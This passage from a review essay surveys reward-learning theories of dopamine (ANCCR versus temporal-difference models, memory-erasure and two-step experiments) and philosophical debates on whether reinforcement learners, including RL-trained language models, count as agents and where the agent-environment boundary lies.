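ANCCR predicts this scaling because it updates its backward memory only at rewards, and that memory has to draw on the same stretch of past experience as its running estimates of how often cues and rewards occur. Each reward must therefore count for more when rewards are rarer. In ordinary TD learning, each pairing counts the same unless the modeller changes the learning rate. The best TD model in the comparison did not reproduce the scaling, but it belonged to a family that Qian and colleagues had already found unable to fit their own data.

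The same laboratory also studied forgetting. Animals that stop responding to a cue because it no longer brings a reward usually relearn within a few trials, so some memory must survive. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) asked what would remove that memory. They taught mice that each of two tones brought sugar half the time. One group then heard only the first tone, without sugar, until the mice stopped licking. Another group heard the first tone without sugar, mixed with trials in which the second tone still brought sugar.

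When sugar began to follow the first tone again, the first group relearned quickly. The second group took as long as it had originally, and 40% of its mice never relearned. A backward learner should behave this way, because only the second group had received rewards without hearing the first tone beforehand. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons during those rewards, the mice kept the old memory.

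Some defenders of prediction errors explain surviving memories by supposing that the animal infers a new situation when rewards stop, and stores a separate memory for it. To test this, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave a third group of mice five days of the first tone without sugar, then further days with only the second tone and its rewards. If the explanation were right, the old memory should have been protected by then, but the mice were still slow to relearn. The type of network that Qian and colleagues used also failed to reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

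Brain anatomy has provided support for TD learning. The algorithm requires a measure of how quickly predicted reward is changing, and Campbell et al. (2025), in *Minimal neural circuit elements for dopaminergic temporal difference learning*, looked for circuitry that could compute it. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reported that the circuit findings strengthened the prediction-error model. A circuit that can compute the error makes the model more biologically plausible, but it doesn't explain why rare rewards produce more learning.

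At the end of 2026, ANCCR cannot account for the announced water, and the TD models tried so far cannot account for the spacing of rewards or the erased memories. The simple chain of 1997 is no longer adequate as a general account. The broader idea of learning from errors has held up better, since ANCCR also uses errors of a kind when it estimates how often events occur.

Both camps also infer a mouse's expectations from its licking, which may be unreliable. TD learning specifies how values change but not how a value produces a lick. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that dopamine drives the response directly as well as teaching the animal. If this is right, suppressing dopamine may change what a mouse does without changing what it has learned.

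### More than one kind of error

The 1997 theory treats dopamine as a single number broadcast widely through the brain. Schultz and colleagues had found that different neurons responded in much the same way to different rewards. Later recordings show more varied responses. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which individual dopamine neurons carried errors about particular features of a task. *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area* (Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues, 2023) argues that the neurons draw on several parallel threads of prediction, rather than the single thread in the standard model.

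Such findings can fit competing models. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* (Garr, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that dopamine in rats tracked the link between a particular cue and a particular reward, and that ANCCR could explain this. Qian and colleagues later reproduced the result with their own TD models.

The tail of the striatum, a region at the back of one of dopamine's main targets, is harder to fit in. Some researchers find signals there that look like errors in predicting threats. Others find errors in predicting the animal's own actions, which are large when it does something it rarely does, whether or not any reward follows. Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, try to bring both under one scheme. Their learner maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a default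 policy:

rₜ₊₁ − τ D(π, πd)

Here D measures how far the current policy π differs from the default πd, and τ sets how much the difference matters. If the default slowly follows what the animal has been doing, the penalty behaves like an action prediction error and favours habits. Threat errors come from innate values, so the animal avoids a looming object without first being hurt. The scheme needs few assumptions, but so far its support comes from simulations that reproduce signals other people recorded.

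### Planning, habit and memory in people

To test these models in people, researchers have mostly studied choices. The best-known experiment is the two-step task from *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011). A person first picks one of two options, here called left and right. Left leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. On each screen the person makes a second choice, which may win money, and the chances of winning change slowly over time.

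Trials with a rare transition are informative because the two kinds of learner respond to them differently. Suppose someone picks left, lands on the blue screen, which usually follows right, and wins. A model-free learner credits the choice that came before the win, so it tends to pick left again. A model-based learner raises its estimate of blue's value and tends to switch to right, which is more likely to lead there. Daw and colleagues found a mixture of the two patterns: people repeated rewarded choices, but less often when the reward had followed a rare transition. Activity in the ventral striatum also reflected both model-free and model-based values.

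The task separates the two strategies only if the model-free learner is simple. *Simple plans or sophisticated habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed that a model-free learner with richer states can imitate planning. It might treat "blue screen and a win last time" as a distinct state and learn from reward to choose the right-hand option there. Its choices would look model-based, although it never works out their consequences.

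Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, questions whether even the simpler part of human reward learning is RL. In the task she analysed, people see pictures and learn which of three keys to press for each. They learn more slowly when there are more pictures. A learner that stores a separate value for each picture and key should learn equally fast however many pictures there are. Collins and others had earlier explained the slowdown by adding working memory, which is fast but holds only a few items, to a slow RL process.

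In her newer model she replaces the slow process with a habit that strengthens whichever key the person pressed, rewarded or not. The habit can therefore strengthen mistakes, and when there are many pictures to learn, people do repeat their earlier errors more than expected from an RL process. They still improve, because working memory guides them towards keys that have been rewarded, and the habit copies what they do. Rewards shape behaviour in this model, but the habit computes no prediction error from them.

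*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) makes fewer assumptions about how living things learn. It trains very small networks to predict an individual person's or animal's next choice from its previous choices and rewards. Across six reward-learning tasks, networks with only one to four units often predicted better than the classical models, including RL models, and as well as much larger networks. These networks are small enough to inspect. With a single unit, one can plot how each combination of choice and reward changes the network's internal value, and compare the curve with the one an RL model implies. Some networks had learned, for example, to update by different amounts depending on their current state, whereas a textbook RL model uses a fixed learning rate.

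These results are evidence that the standard models do not fully describe choice, but they do not rule out a more complicated form of RL. A two-unit network that predicts a rat's choices is also not evidence that the rat's brain contains anything resembling two units.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Different learning rules can produce exactly the same choices. The projective-simulation robot in the invasion game moves left with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n rewards for doing so. A second robot could learn by Bayes' rule instead, without weighted links. It starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 that the arrow means "left" as equally likely, updates this belief after each attack, and moves left as often as it expects the attacker to. After n attacks to the left, it also moves left with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2).

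As long as both robots keep blocking the attacker, nobody could tell them apart by analysing their choices. The difference shows after a wrong move, when the first robot gets no reward and changes nothing, while the second sees that the attacker went left and learns as much from its mistake as from a success.

A researcher who fitted only the first model to the second robot's successes would report an excellent fit, and collecting more of the same data would not reveal the error. Finding it requires a situation in which the candidate rules predict different behaviour. This is why the experiments with spoiled food, unannounced water and suppressed dopamine neurons are more informative than many further sessions of ordinary training. Even these experiments can rule out only the candidates that somebody thought to include.

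By this standard, the evidence that animals learn from unexpected outcomes is strong, and interventions on dopamine neurons support it. The evidence that they run a particular RL algorithm is much weaker. (An imperfect model may still explain something.)

### Organisms without brains

RL has a shorter record with cells and tissues. Seifert, Sealander and colleagues (2023), in *From reinforcement learning to agency*, propose it as a mathematical toolkit for studying them. One of their examples is the planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. Barium poisons its cells, and the head degenerates. Within a week or two the worm grows a new head that tolerates barium, after changing the activity of only a handful of genes. Planarians do not encounter barium in the wild, so they have not evolved a specific response to it. Seifert and colleagues also argue that the cells turn over too slowly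 for natural selection among them to produce this tolerance.

The worm's response is easy to describe in RL terms, with the pattern of gene activity as the state, turning a gene up or down as an action, and relief from damage as the reward. Finding a reward that fits the behaviour after the event does not test this description, because any fixed behaviour maximises some reward, even if only one that gives 1 for whatever the organism does. A feedback process that keeps adjusting genes until the damage stops would also produce a healthy head, without needing to learn any values.

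For a real test, researchers would have to state the reward in advance and make a prediction that does not also follow from simple feedback. They could expose the same worms to barium repeatedly and measure whether the worms adapt faster, then change which gene adjustments bring relief and see whether the worms' responses change accordingly. Seifert and colleagues propose a research programme and do not report such a test.

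They do identify a problem that RL might help with, which is how to assign credit among the parts of a body. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, the skin of its paw touches the lever and its gut receives the food, but no single cell experiences both, so something has to connect the two. They also judge a description by how well it helps an observer predict and control a system. An RL description could meet that standard if doctors could use it to find which signals make a tissue regrow, even if no cell in the tissue computes a value.

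## Is a reinforcement learner an agent or a simulation of one?

Nobody yet knows whether anything in a regrowing tissue computes values. A Go program does, because its programmers wrote code to compute them, but people disagree about whether this makes the program an agent.

### What RL adds to other kinds of learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and he tried to explain this in terms simple enough to apply to a bird. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, restates his theory as three conditions. A system's output is an action if:

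- an internal state of the system correlates with some feature of the environment,
- the system learns to produce the output when it is in that state, and
- it learns this partly because of the correlation.

A bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at a pellet, finds it tasty, and comes to peck whenever that state occurs. If the state had occurred in response to pebbles instead, pecking would have brought no reward and the habit would not have formed. Dretske concluded that the state represents red pellets, and that the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

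The learning requirement excludes thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Both have internal states that track something and trigger a response, but the connection was made by engineers in the thermostat and by evolution in the plant. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why the connection has to come from learning. Butlin largely accepts the requirement but argues that Dretske's theory still counts too many systems as agents.

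The counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training it receives a picture and gives each category a probability. It then receives the correct label, and an algorithm adjusts the network's connections to make that label more likely next time. After enough pictures, a certain pattern of activity goes with pandas and triggers the output "panda", and it does so because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't pursue anything. It performs a function, as a heart does, and Butlin does not count hearts as agents. (Okasha's "minimal agents" do include hearts, so Butlin's minimal agency is more demanding than his.)

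AlexNet used supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the correct output and the system's answers do not affect which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner gets only a reward as feedback, and its actions help determine what it faces next. It has to use that influence to do well. For the blackbird, leaving an exhausted patch has only instrumental value, because it leads to a fresh patch.

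Butlin proposes that something is an agent if and only if it responds selectively to its inputs as a result of learning that is sensitive to instrumental value. Such learning must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it must serve to increase some form of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

Most RL systems meet this condition, but not all. If the discount rate γ is 0, only the next reward counts and the blackbird digs in exhausted ground for ever. So by Butlin's standard, changing one number can turn an agent into a non-agent. Butlin also excludes programs for problems like Sutton and Barto's ten options, because choosing an option never changes the situation. But a learner doesn't have to record which state followed which. One method averages the total reward that came after each action, and Butlin counts it as agency because the states an action leads to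 affect those totals.

It is harder to show that the condition is the right one for agency. Butlin supports it with a theory of where norms come from. The heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection kept the hearts that pumped. Learning also keeps whatever had the right effects, so it too can create standards of success. Lasting because of one's effects isn't enough, though. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. In AlexNet, learning gives functions to parts of the network. In RL, we can also explain what the whole system does by how it contributes to reward over an episode, and Butlin thinks this is what it means to have a goal. If a Go program sacrifices a stone, the move succeeds or fails according to whether it helps to win the game. Critics can still reply that this standard comes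 from the designers rather than from the program itself.

The theory also implies that two systems can behave identically when only one of them is an agent, which many people will find hard to accept. An engineer could record what a trained reinforcement learner does in every situation and use supervised learning to make a second network do the same. Butlin counts only the original as an agent, because the second network's training did not depend on the later consequences of its outputs.

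Copying makes this harder to defend. If the engineer copies the original's weights (the strengths of its connections) to another computer, the copying process, like the mimic's training, doesn't respond to the consequences of actions. It would be odd to deny that the copy is an agent, since the same learned mechanism produces its outputs. But the mimic's behaviour also derives from the original's learning, through the recorded examples. To separate the two cases, Butlin would have to explain why copying weights can transfer agency but copying behaviour can't.

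### How designers hand over control

Räz gives a different reason for thinking that history matters. An agent has to control what it does, so the mechanism behind its behaviour must be its own, and he argues that an agent can only come to own that mechanism by learning. He compares three versions of the invasion game's robot, which has to move in the direction an attacker's arrow indicates.

The designers of one robot have wired in the correct response to every arrow, so it never makes a mistake, but all the credit belongs to them. Another robot moves at random and cannot learn, so it is right half the time and nobody controls its choices. A third robot also starts by moving at random, but it can learn. Räz does not count its first moves as actions, because they result from the designers' settings and chance. After training, its probabilities come from its own successes, not from chance or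 the designers. Räz calls these probabilities simple "reasons" and the later moves very rudimentary actions.

A formal model makes this transfer of control visible, because one can list what the designers fixed and what they left to the agent. In the basic robot, the designers fixed the layout of the network and the learning rule, and left only the weights of the connections to the robot. A later version can also add clips for categories such as "green, whichever way the arrow points", which gives it control over part of the layout. The designers still write the rule for adding clips, so the robot never gets complete control.

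Designers also have practical reasons to let learners find their own solutions. If each square of a ten-by-ten maze may or may not contain a wall, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible mazes, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to store a route for each. Räz discusses a smaller maze whose shortest route took 14 steps. Projective-simulation learners cut their average trip through it from several hundred steps to about 15 without anybody giving them a route.

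The comparison of the robots shows that neither a designer's wiring nor chance gives a system control, but it doesn't show that only learning can. A newly hatched turtle crawls towards the sea without having learned to, and its behaviour is neither random nor the work of a designer. Räz accepts a similar result for people, saying that nobody is an agent at birth. To extend this to the turtle, he would have to explain why an evolved mechanism cannot be the turtle's own.

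Räz and Butlin also disagree about whether the basic robot is an agent. Butlin requires that a system has learned to use its effects on the world. The robot doesn't meet this condition because its moves don't affect which arrow the attacker shows next, so it has no instrumental relationships to learn. Räz requires only that the mechanism be the robot's own.

Räz warns against carelessly generalising from such a model to people. Some of its features may be real features of agency and others may result from its simplicity, so he wants researchers to check any hypothesis it suggests against studies of people and animals. He points out that even calling a setting "forgetfulness" is a metaphor. The clean division between what the designers set and what the robot learned may also result from the model's simplicity. In a child, genes, upbringing and experience affect one another from the beginning,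 and nobody can list separately what was set and what was learned.

### Acting for reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and argues that some RL systems act for reasons. These are the systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead. The argument has four steps:

1. To act for a reason is to represent a fact that counts in favour of an action, given one's goals, and to act on the basis of it.
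2. A model-based learner represents which states its actions lead to and how valuable those states are.
3. Given the learner's goals, some of these facts count in favour of particular actions.
4. The learner chooses its actions on the basis of these representations.

The model-based rat in the maze fits this description because it changes its route based on what the boxes contain, whereas the model-free rat changes its route only because a stored number has fallen. Steps 2 and 4 are easy to check in a program, since an engineer can alter an entry in the model and see whether the choice changes. Step 3 assumes that the learner has goals, and Butlin's theory of norms was meant to establish that it does.

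In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung objects to step 1. When a person reaches for a cup, their brain may calculate the outcomes of possible movements through processes they can neither experience nor reflect on. Step 1 would count these calculations as the person's reasons, but they do not seem to be. Dung argues that Butlin has described only goal-directed control, which requires less than intentional action does. Acting for reasons requires beliefs that the system can combine with different goals and revise in light of evidence. It may also require the ability to consider one's reasons as reasons and to endorse or reject them. Dung thinks that some model-based systems might already have such beliefs, and leaves open whether a system could own its reasons without reflecting on them.

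Butlin and Dung could agree on everything a given program computes and still disagree about whether it acts for reasons. One drawback of requiring reflection is that it probably excludes a dog that scratches at a cupboard because there are biscuits inside.

### Which properties survive simulation

Räz's robot defends doors that exist only in a computer. Simulating a process means reproducing its pattern, while realising it means being an instance of it. A weather program can simulate a storm in great detail, but it produces no rain. Perhaps RL programs likewise simulate agency without realising it.

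*The Physics of Symbols* (Pattee, 2001) considers a similar problem about life. In 1892 the statistician Karl Pearson asked what physically distinguishes the living from the lifeless. Some computer models of life, in which digital organisms copy themselves and evolve, leave out physics. According to Pattee, people who build such models would answer that life consists of abstract relations, regardless of the material. He objects that the models apply equally well to lifeless systems, so they do not answer Pearson's question.

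John Searle made a comparable argument about the mind with his Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for matching Chinese symbols, and his replies pass for those of a native speaker. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand the conversation, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

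One reply is to connect the program to a robot. A program that steers a real vacuum cleaner moves real dust, so there is no need to simulate a room. Searle answered that the man in his Chinese room could sit inside the robot, receive symbols from a camera, send out symbols that move its arms, and still understand nothing. Pattee grants that robots act in a real environment, but considers controlling movement only one aspect of life. Robots do not reliably copy themselves or evolve new sense organs.

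Searle's argument is about understanding, which minimal agency may not require. A bacterium swims up a sugar gradient without understanding sugar. Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that the vacuum cleaner fails to act. It is a stronger objection to the claim that some programs act for reasons, if having a reason requires understanding it.

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, David Chalmers responds to Searle by arguing that mentality is an "organizational invariant", meaning that it depends on a system's pattern of causes and effects and would survive a change of material that preserved the pattern. Chess has this property, since two programs that play each other are playing a real game, but wetness does not, since no arrangement of silicon chips is wet. Chalmers and Searle disagree about whether the mind is like chess or wetness in this respect.

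The test is easier to apply to separate features of agency than to the mind as a whole. Learning passes, because a program that learns to play better really does play better. Choosing by comparing predicted outcomes and sensitivity to instrumental value also pass, because both are matters of what the program's behavior depends on. Whether the program affects the outside world depends on what it is connected to. Dung treats this as a separate dimension of agency, called efficacy, on which a program in a video game scores low and a robot that needs no human help scores high.

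A program running the blackbird's MDP only simulates foraging. When it chooses to fly, it subtracts 1 from a total and does not get any hungrier. If agency requires a system to keep itself in existence, as Barandiaran and colleagues hold, then the program only simulates agency for the same reason.

A running program can therefore simulate one thing and be an instance of another. The blackbird program only simulates foraging, but it actually learns and selects among its options. Butlin's conditions concern only inputs, outputs, learning and feedback, so the program can satisfy them without real dust or worms. Anyone who denies that it is an agent has to name something else that agency requires and show that the program lacks it.

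### Stricter requirements

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, proposes such a requirement, defining agency by a single essential property, the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's own actions. Both natural and artificial systems can have this property. The tic-tac-toe learner apparently lacks it, since it has no model of its opponent, but it still counts as an agent on Butlin's account because it learned from what followed its moves. The Dyna learner in the maze does better on Davoody Beni's requirement, because its model predicts where a step would take it before it moves.

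A learner can use a model to predict what would happen if it acted in a certain way, or to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. After a failed block, for example, the robot that learns by Bayes' rule could work out which move would have stopped the attacker. This second use is closer to regret, and a learner can plan well with predictions alone.

Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, asks whether an RL system could deserve praise or blame. Suppose a learner's reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each outcome, gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The learner may end up with grapes by accident or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if its value estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will choose cheese. It also cannot learn to prefer grapes, because the reward function is the standard by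 which it learns. Similarly, a system whose reward function favors bad deeds over good ones cannot knowingly and competently do good, and cannot learn to want to. Sripada concludes that such a system is not morally responsible for the bad things it does. If human minds are RL systems, the same is true of people, but Sripada regards whether they are as an open empirical question.

People do come to care about new things. Sripada gives the example of a fan who grows attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, by spending time with a father and friends. Biology specifies only the basis on which such attachments form, not the team.

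Sripada considers several ways out:

- A larger environment gives the learner more to do but leaves its aims unchanged.
- Random choices make it less predictable, not more responsible.
- A higher-order reward function could let it select its own reward function, but somebody would have to specify the higher-order one.
- Its reward could be for doing whatever morality requires. It could equally be for doing whatever its selfish interests require, and then the conclusions of moral reasoning would not motivate it.

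A subtler reply is that learners with different aims might converge, just as people with different initial beliefs tend to converge in Bayesian learning as evidence accumulates. Sripada answers that beliefs correspond to a learner's values and policies, which change with experience, and that the reward function corresponds to the standard that makes a belief accurate, which evidence does not change.

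The weakest step in the argument is from "could not knowingly have chosen otherwise" to "not responsible", which Sripada supports by intuition. Someone may be so kind that she could never knowingly choose to be cruel, and most people think better of her for it. Sripada could reply that such a person does not deserve the praise. Either way, the argument is no reason to deny that the learner is an agent. It assumes that the learner selects its actions knowingly and competently, and people already treat cats as agents without holding them morally responsible.

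### A language model trained by RL

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. They then usually train it further, and much of this training is RL, with rewards for good answers or completed tasks. The criteria give different results for the two kinds of training.

| Criterion | Trained only to predict text | Also trained by RL on long tasks |
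|---|---|---|
| Learned, selective responses | Yes | Yes |
| Learning that is sensitive to later consequences | No | Yes, where RL shaped the behaviour |
| Control acquired by learning | Partly: it learned its weights, but only by imitating text | More: its own successes also shaped them |
| Counterfactual models of its own actions | Doubtful: it can describe consequences without using them to choose | Plausible when it compares plans before acting |
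| Moral responsibility, on Sripada's argument | No | No |

In 2022, Butlin explained the "no" in the second row. While a model learns to predict text, its outputs don't affect its next input. In use, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but its training hasn't taught it to take advantage of this.

RL can teach a model to write intermediate steps that help it reach a correct answer. Sripada shows a model reasoning through a puzzle: Julia has two sisters and one brother, Martin, so how many sisters does Martin have? Before answering, the model writes that there are three girls in total. If its developers reward only correct answers, this sentence gets no reward by itself. RL reinforces it because answers that follow such sentences are more often right, which gives the sentence instrumental value in Butlin's sense.

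One could object that this depends on what we count as one action. If each word is an action, answering the puzzle is a long episode in which earlier actions affect later inputs. If the whole answer is a single action, there is one choice and one reward, as in the ten-option problem, and Butlin's condition fails. Tasks that involve tools avoid this difficulty. When a model runs code and gets back an error message, it receives an input that it did not write, and its next step depends on that input.

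It is also hard to tell which of a model's outputs are actions. A model may apologise because people in its training text apologised in similar situations, or because apologies led to reward. On Butlin's account, the apology is an action only to the extent that reward explains it, but the text looks the same in both cases. Butlin's mimic also exists in practice, because developers often train smaller models to imitate the answers of larger ones.

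Dung judged that ChatGPT lacked even minimal autonomy, because it did nothing until someone sent it a prompt, and that language models which only produce text lack efficacy. These judgements depend as much on the software around the model as on the model itself, so they apply to the two together. If developers put the same weights into a program that lets the model use a computer for hours without further prompts, it scores higher on both autonomy and efficacy.

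In *Representation and Agency*, Shea (2026) adds that designers have to give AI agents capacities for consistency and unity of purpose, which accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked. This is not much of a problem for the blackbird program, since all its choices serve one total. A language model that follows one aim in one conversation and an incompatible aim in the next may meet Butlin's conditions without being a single agent with a purpose of its own.

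Developers usually fix a model's weights after training. Butlin argues that a system that has finished learning can still act, because whether an output is an action depends on the process that led to it. Butlin therefore rejects the view that an agent must be able to learn from reward, which would mean that the model stops being an agent on release. Evidence from severe amnesia supports Butlin's position, because someone who cannot form lasting new memories can still make a cup of tea on purpose.

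In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish dispositions like fragility from abilities that depend on practice. A vase is fragile whether or not anything ever hits it, but a dog has to practice to learn to sit on command, and loses the ability without more practice. They argue that RL systems can have abilities of this general kind, whereas systems built on logical rules have only dispositions like fragility. They add that the abilities of truly intelligent artificial systems differ enough from human ones to form a type of their own. The distinction makes fixed weights look more important, because a model with fixed weights acquired its abilities by practice, as the dog did, but now keeps them without it, as the vase keeps its fragility, and would work just as well after ten years in storage.

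Keeping a skill without practice is hardly a defect in itself, but practice also adapts the skill to a changing world, and fixed weights can prevent that. If somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, a fixed table of actions will fail just as the thermostat does. A language model with fixed weights can do better, because it can infer from the falling temperatures in its input that the switch's effect has changed. It will repeat the mistake in a new conversation unless someone has saved a note for it to read.

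## Where does the agent end and the environment begin?

When a language model reads a saved note about its mistake, the agent remembers the mistake if the note is part of the agent, but has forgotten it and is only reading about it if the note is part of the environment. RL theory gives little guidance on which description to prefer.

### A model of only one side

One reason is that the field has a standard model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues call this imbalance the "environment spotlight".

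Q-learning, a popular algorithm, is one way of building a learner rather than a general model of an agent, just as a particular maze is only one example of an environment. It stores a value for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the value of the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. This doesn't describe a projective-simulation robot, which stores link weights, or a rat that compares predicted outcomes.

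An MDP can represent the maze, the blackbird's lawn and a game of Go, so a theorem about MDPs applies to all of them. One such theorem is that every MDP has at least one optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. There is no comparable body of theorems about agents in general. According to Abel and colleagues, the field struggles even to define precisely how model-based and model-free agents differ.

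Several candidates for a general model have since appeared. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define a bounded agent by a finite set of internal states, a policy that depends on them, and a filter that determines which signals get in. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) places the agent inside its environment as a small automaton whose internal states limit its capacity. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) models the agent and the environment separately, then together as a single process with no outside input.

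These proposals all use inputs, outputs and internal states, but someone still has to decide which parts of the world count as each. The joint model starts with signals already divided into actions and observations, and Martin and colleagues count a robot's camera as part of the robot's environment.

### Moving the line

A program that learns to play a video game often shrinks each high-resolution screen image before a neural network estimates values from it. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that one can assign the shrinking to the environment, which then supplies small images, or to the agent, which then receives large ones. One can also assign the early layers of the network to either side, and the program runs identically in every case.

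Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, which we can imagine as two screens. The only available action earns a reward of 1 after the first screen and 0 after the second. If the shrinking makes the screens look alike, the learner predicts 0.5 for both.

| | Shrinking belongs to the agent | Shrinking belongs to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| States of the environment | Two | One |
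| True values | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Learner's estimates | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average reward that a standard theorem guarantees | At least −0.5 | At least 0.5 |
| Average reward in fact | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The same estimate is always wrong under one boundary and exactly right under the other. The Bellman error, which measures how far value estimates are from satisfying the Bellman equation, therefore depends on the boundary. Jiang concludes that a learner cannot determine the Bellman error of a single set of estimates from any amount of ordinary experience.

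The optimal policy can change too. To adapt another of Jiang's examples, suppose a robot's task ends at two doors. There is a prize behind one of them, and a sign shows which one. The robot's earlier actions set the chance p, between 0.5 and 1, that the prize is behind the left door. The robot can't read the sign because its camera blurs the image too much.

If the blurry camera is part of the environment, no readable sign reaches the agent, so the best policy is to make p as high as possible and then go left. If the camera is part of the agent, the environment supplies a readable sign, and the best policy is to read it. That policy wins every time whatever p is, so raising p gains nothing. A robot with the blurry camera could learn nothing useful by imitating this policy, because it can't read the sign.

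A modeller can even draw the boundary so that the environment contains no chance. Suppose a computer generates all the dice rolls for a game of backgammon in advance, and the modeller includes the list in the state. Each move then has only one possible result, and the optimal policy is that of a player who knows every future roll.

Other quantities stay the same wherever the boundary lies. One is a given policy's average return from the start of the task, because anyone can measure it by running the policy many times and averaging the total rewards. Jiang also analysed one standard algorithm in a way that makes its assumptions and guarantees independent of the boundary.

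### Four commitments

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that agency itself, like values and policies, is relative in this way. They say an observer needs a frame of reference to decide whether a thermostat or a bird is an agent. This frame is a commitment about each of the four conditions in their version of the 2009 definition.

The boundary between agent and environment can seem to shift with what the agent is doing. The physicist Niels Bohr imagined a person holding a stick. The stick seems to be part of the person when they use it to feel their way in the dark, but part of the surroundings when they examine it.

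An observer deciding whether a system is the source of its own action has to choose which variables to include in a causal model. Abel and colleagues cite a method that Kenton and colleagues (2023) developed for finding agents in such models. The method may find an agent with one plausible choice of variables but not with another.

The third commitment concerns goals. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out a reward function from behaviour. Its oldest difficulty is that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour at all. If every reward is 0, then

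Gₜ = 0 + γ × 0 + γ² × 0 + … = 0

for every policy. No policy can do better than another, so they are all optimal. A blackbird that digs, a blackbird that flies in circles and a rock that rolls downhill (if one calls rolling its "decision") all maximise this reward perfectly. To rule it out, researchers add a principle from outside the data, such as a preference for simpler explanations. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system has a meaningful goal depends on which principle the observer adopts.

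Adaptivity has the same problem. The blackbird adapts if any change of action counts, such as flying instead of digging, but not if only a change of policy counts, because it follows one fixed rule all morning.

### Is a necessary choice an arbitrary one?

Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary. Their examples support a weaker claim, that an observer has to choose and that more than one choice is sometimes reasonable. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work.

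Speed depends on a frame of reference. A train passenger moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and at 0 relative to the seat. A simple rule converts one speed into the other, and anyone who said that the passenger moves at 40 relative to the track would be wrong. If agency depended on a frame in this way, observers could still be wrong about it.

In the case of the two doors, where the boundary should go depends on the question being asked. Someone who wants to know how well this robot can do should put the camera outside the agent, because the robot has to act on blurred images. Someone considering a better camera should put it inside, to find out what a robot that could read the sign would achieve. If the robot can raise p to at most 0.8, a sharp camera would let it win every time instead of four times in five.

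The zero reward is also a poor reason for calling goals arbitrary, because it fits any behaviour. Suppose an observer knows all the rewards on the blackbird's lawn except the penalty for flying. Seeing the bird leave exhausted patches shows only that the penalty is less than about 1.95. But the observer can also scatter worms on exhausted patches until the bird stays. If the penalty is 1, the bird should stay once the reward for digging there exceeds about 0.86. If the penalty is 0.5, the reward must exceed about 1.05. Unlike the zero reward, each of these hypotheses about what the bird is after predicts when it will stay, and so can be wrong. The test assumes that the bird maximises discounted reward, but it gives the observer a reason to prefer one account to another.

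*Cartesian Frames* offers a more formal treatment of how different frames relate. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, represent each way of dividing the world into agent and environment as a table. The rows are what the agent can do, the columns are the states the environment can be in, and each entry is the outcome. In one of their examples a driver chooses between two roads, and the entries are numbers for how much she likes each result:

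| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Two rows with identical entries count as the same act, so adding a separate row for "highway with the radio on" would not change the situation the table describes, provided the radio made no difference to the outcome. Garrabrant and colleagues also define maps from one table to another. With these maps, they can describe a company as a single agent, or as a sales department and a finance department that act together, and state exactly how the two descriptions are related.

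The theory can show when two frames differ only in notation, but not which frame is right. Swapping the rows and columns of the driver's table makes the weather the agent and the driver its environment, and the mathematics works just as well. Treating the driver as the agent requires a further reason, such as the fact that she takes the forecast into account while the weather doesn't respond to her.

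Abel and colleagues suggest that frames might be compared by how well they predict or explain. If such a comparison can rank frames, their word "arbitrary" is too strong.

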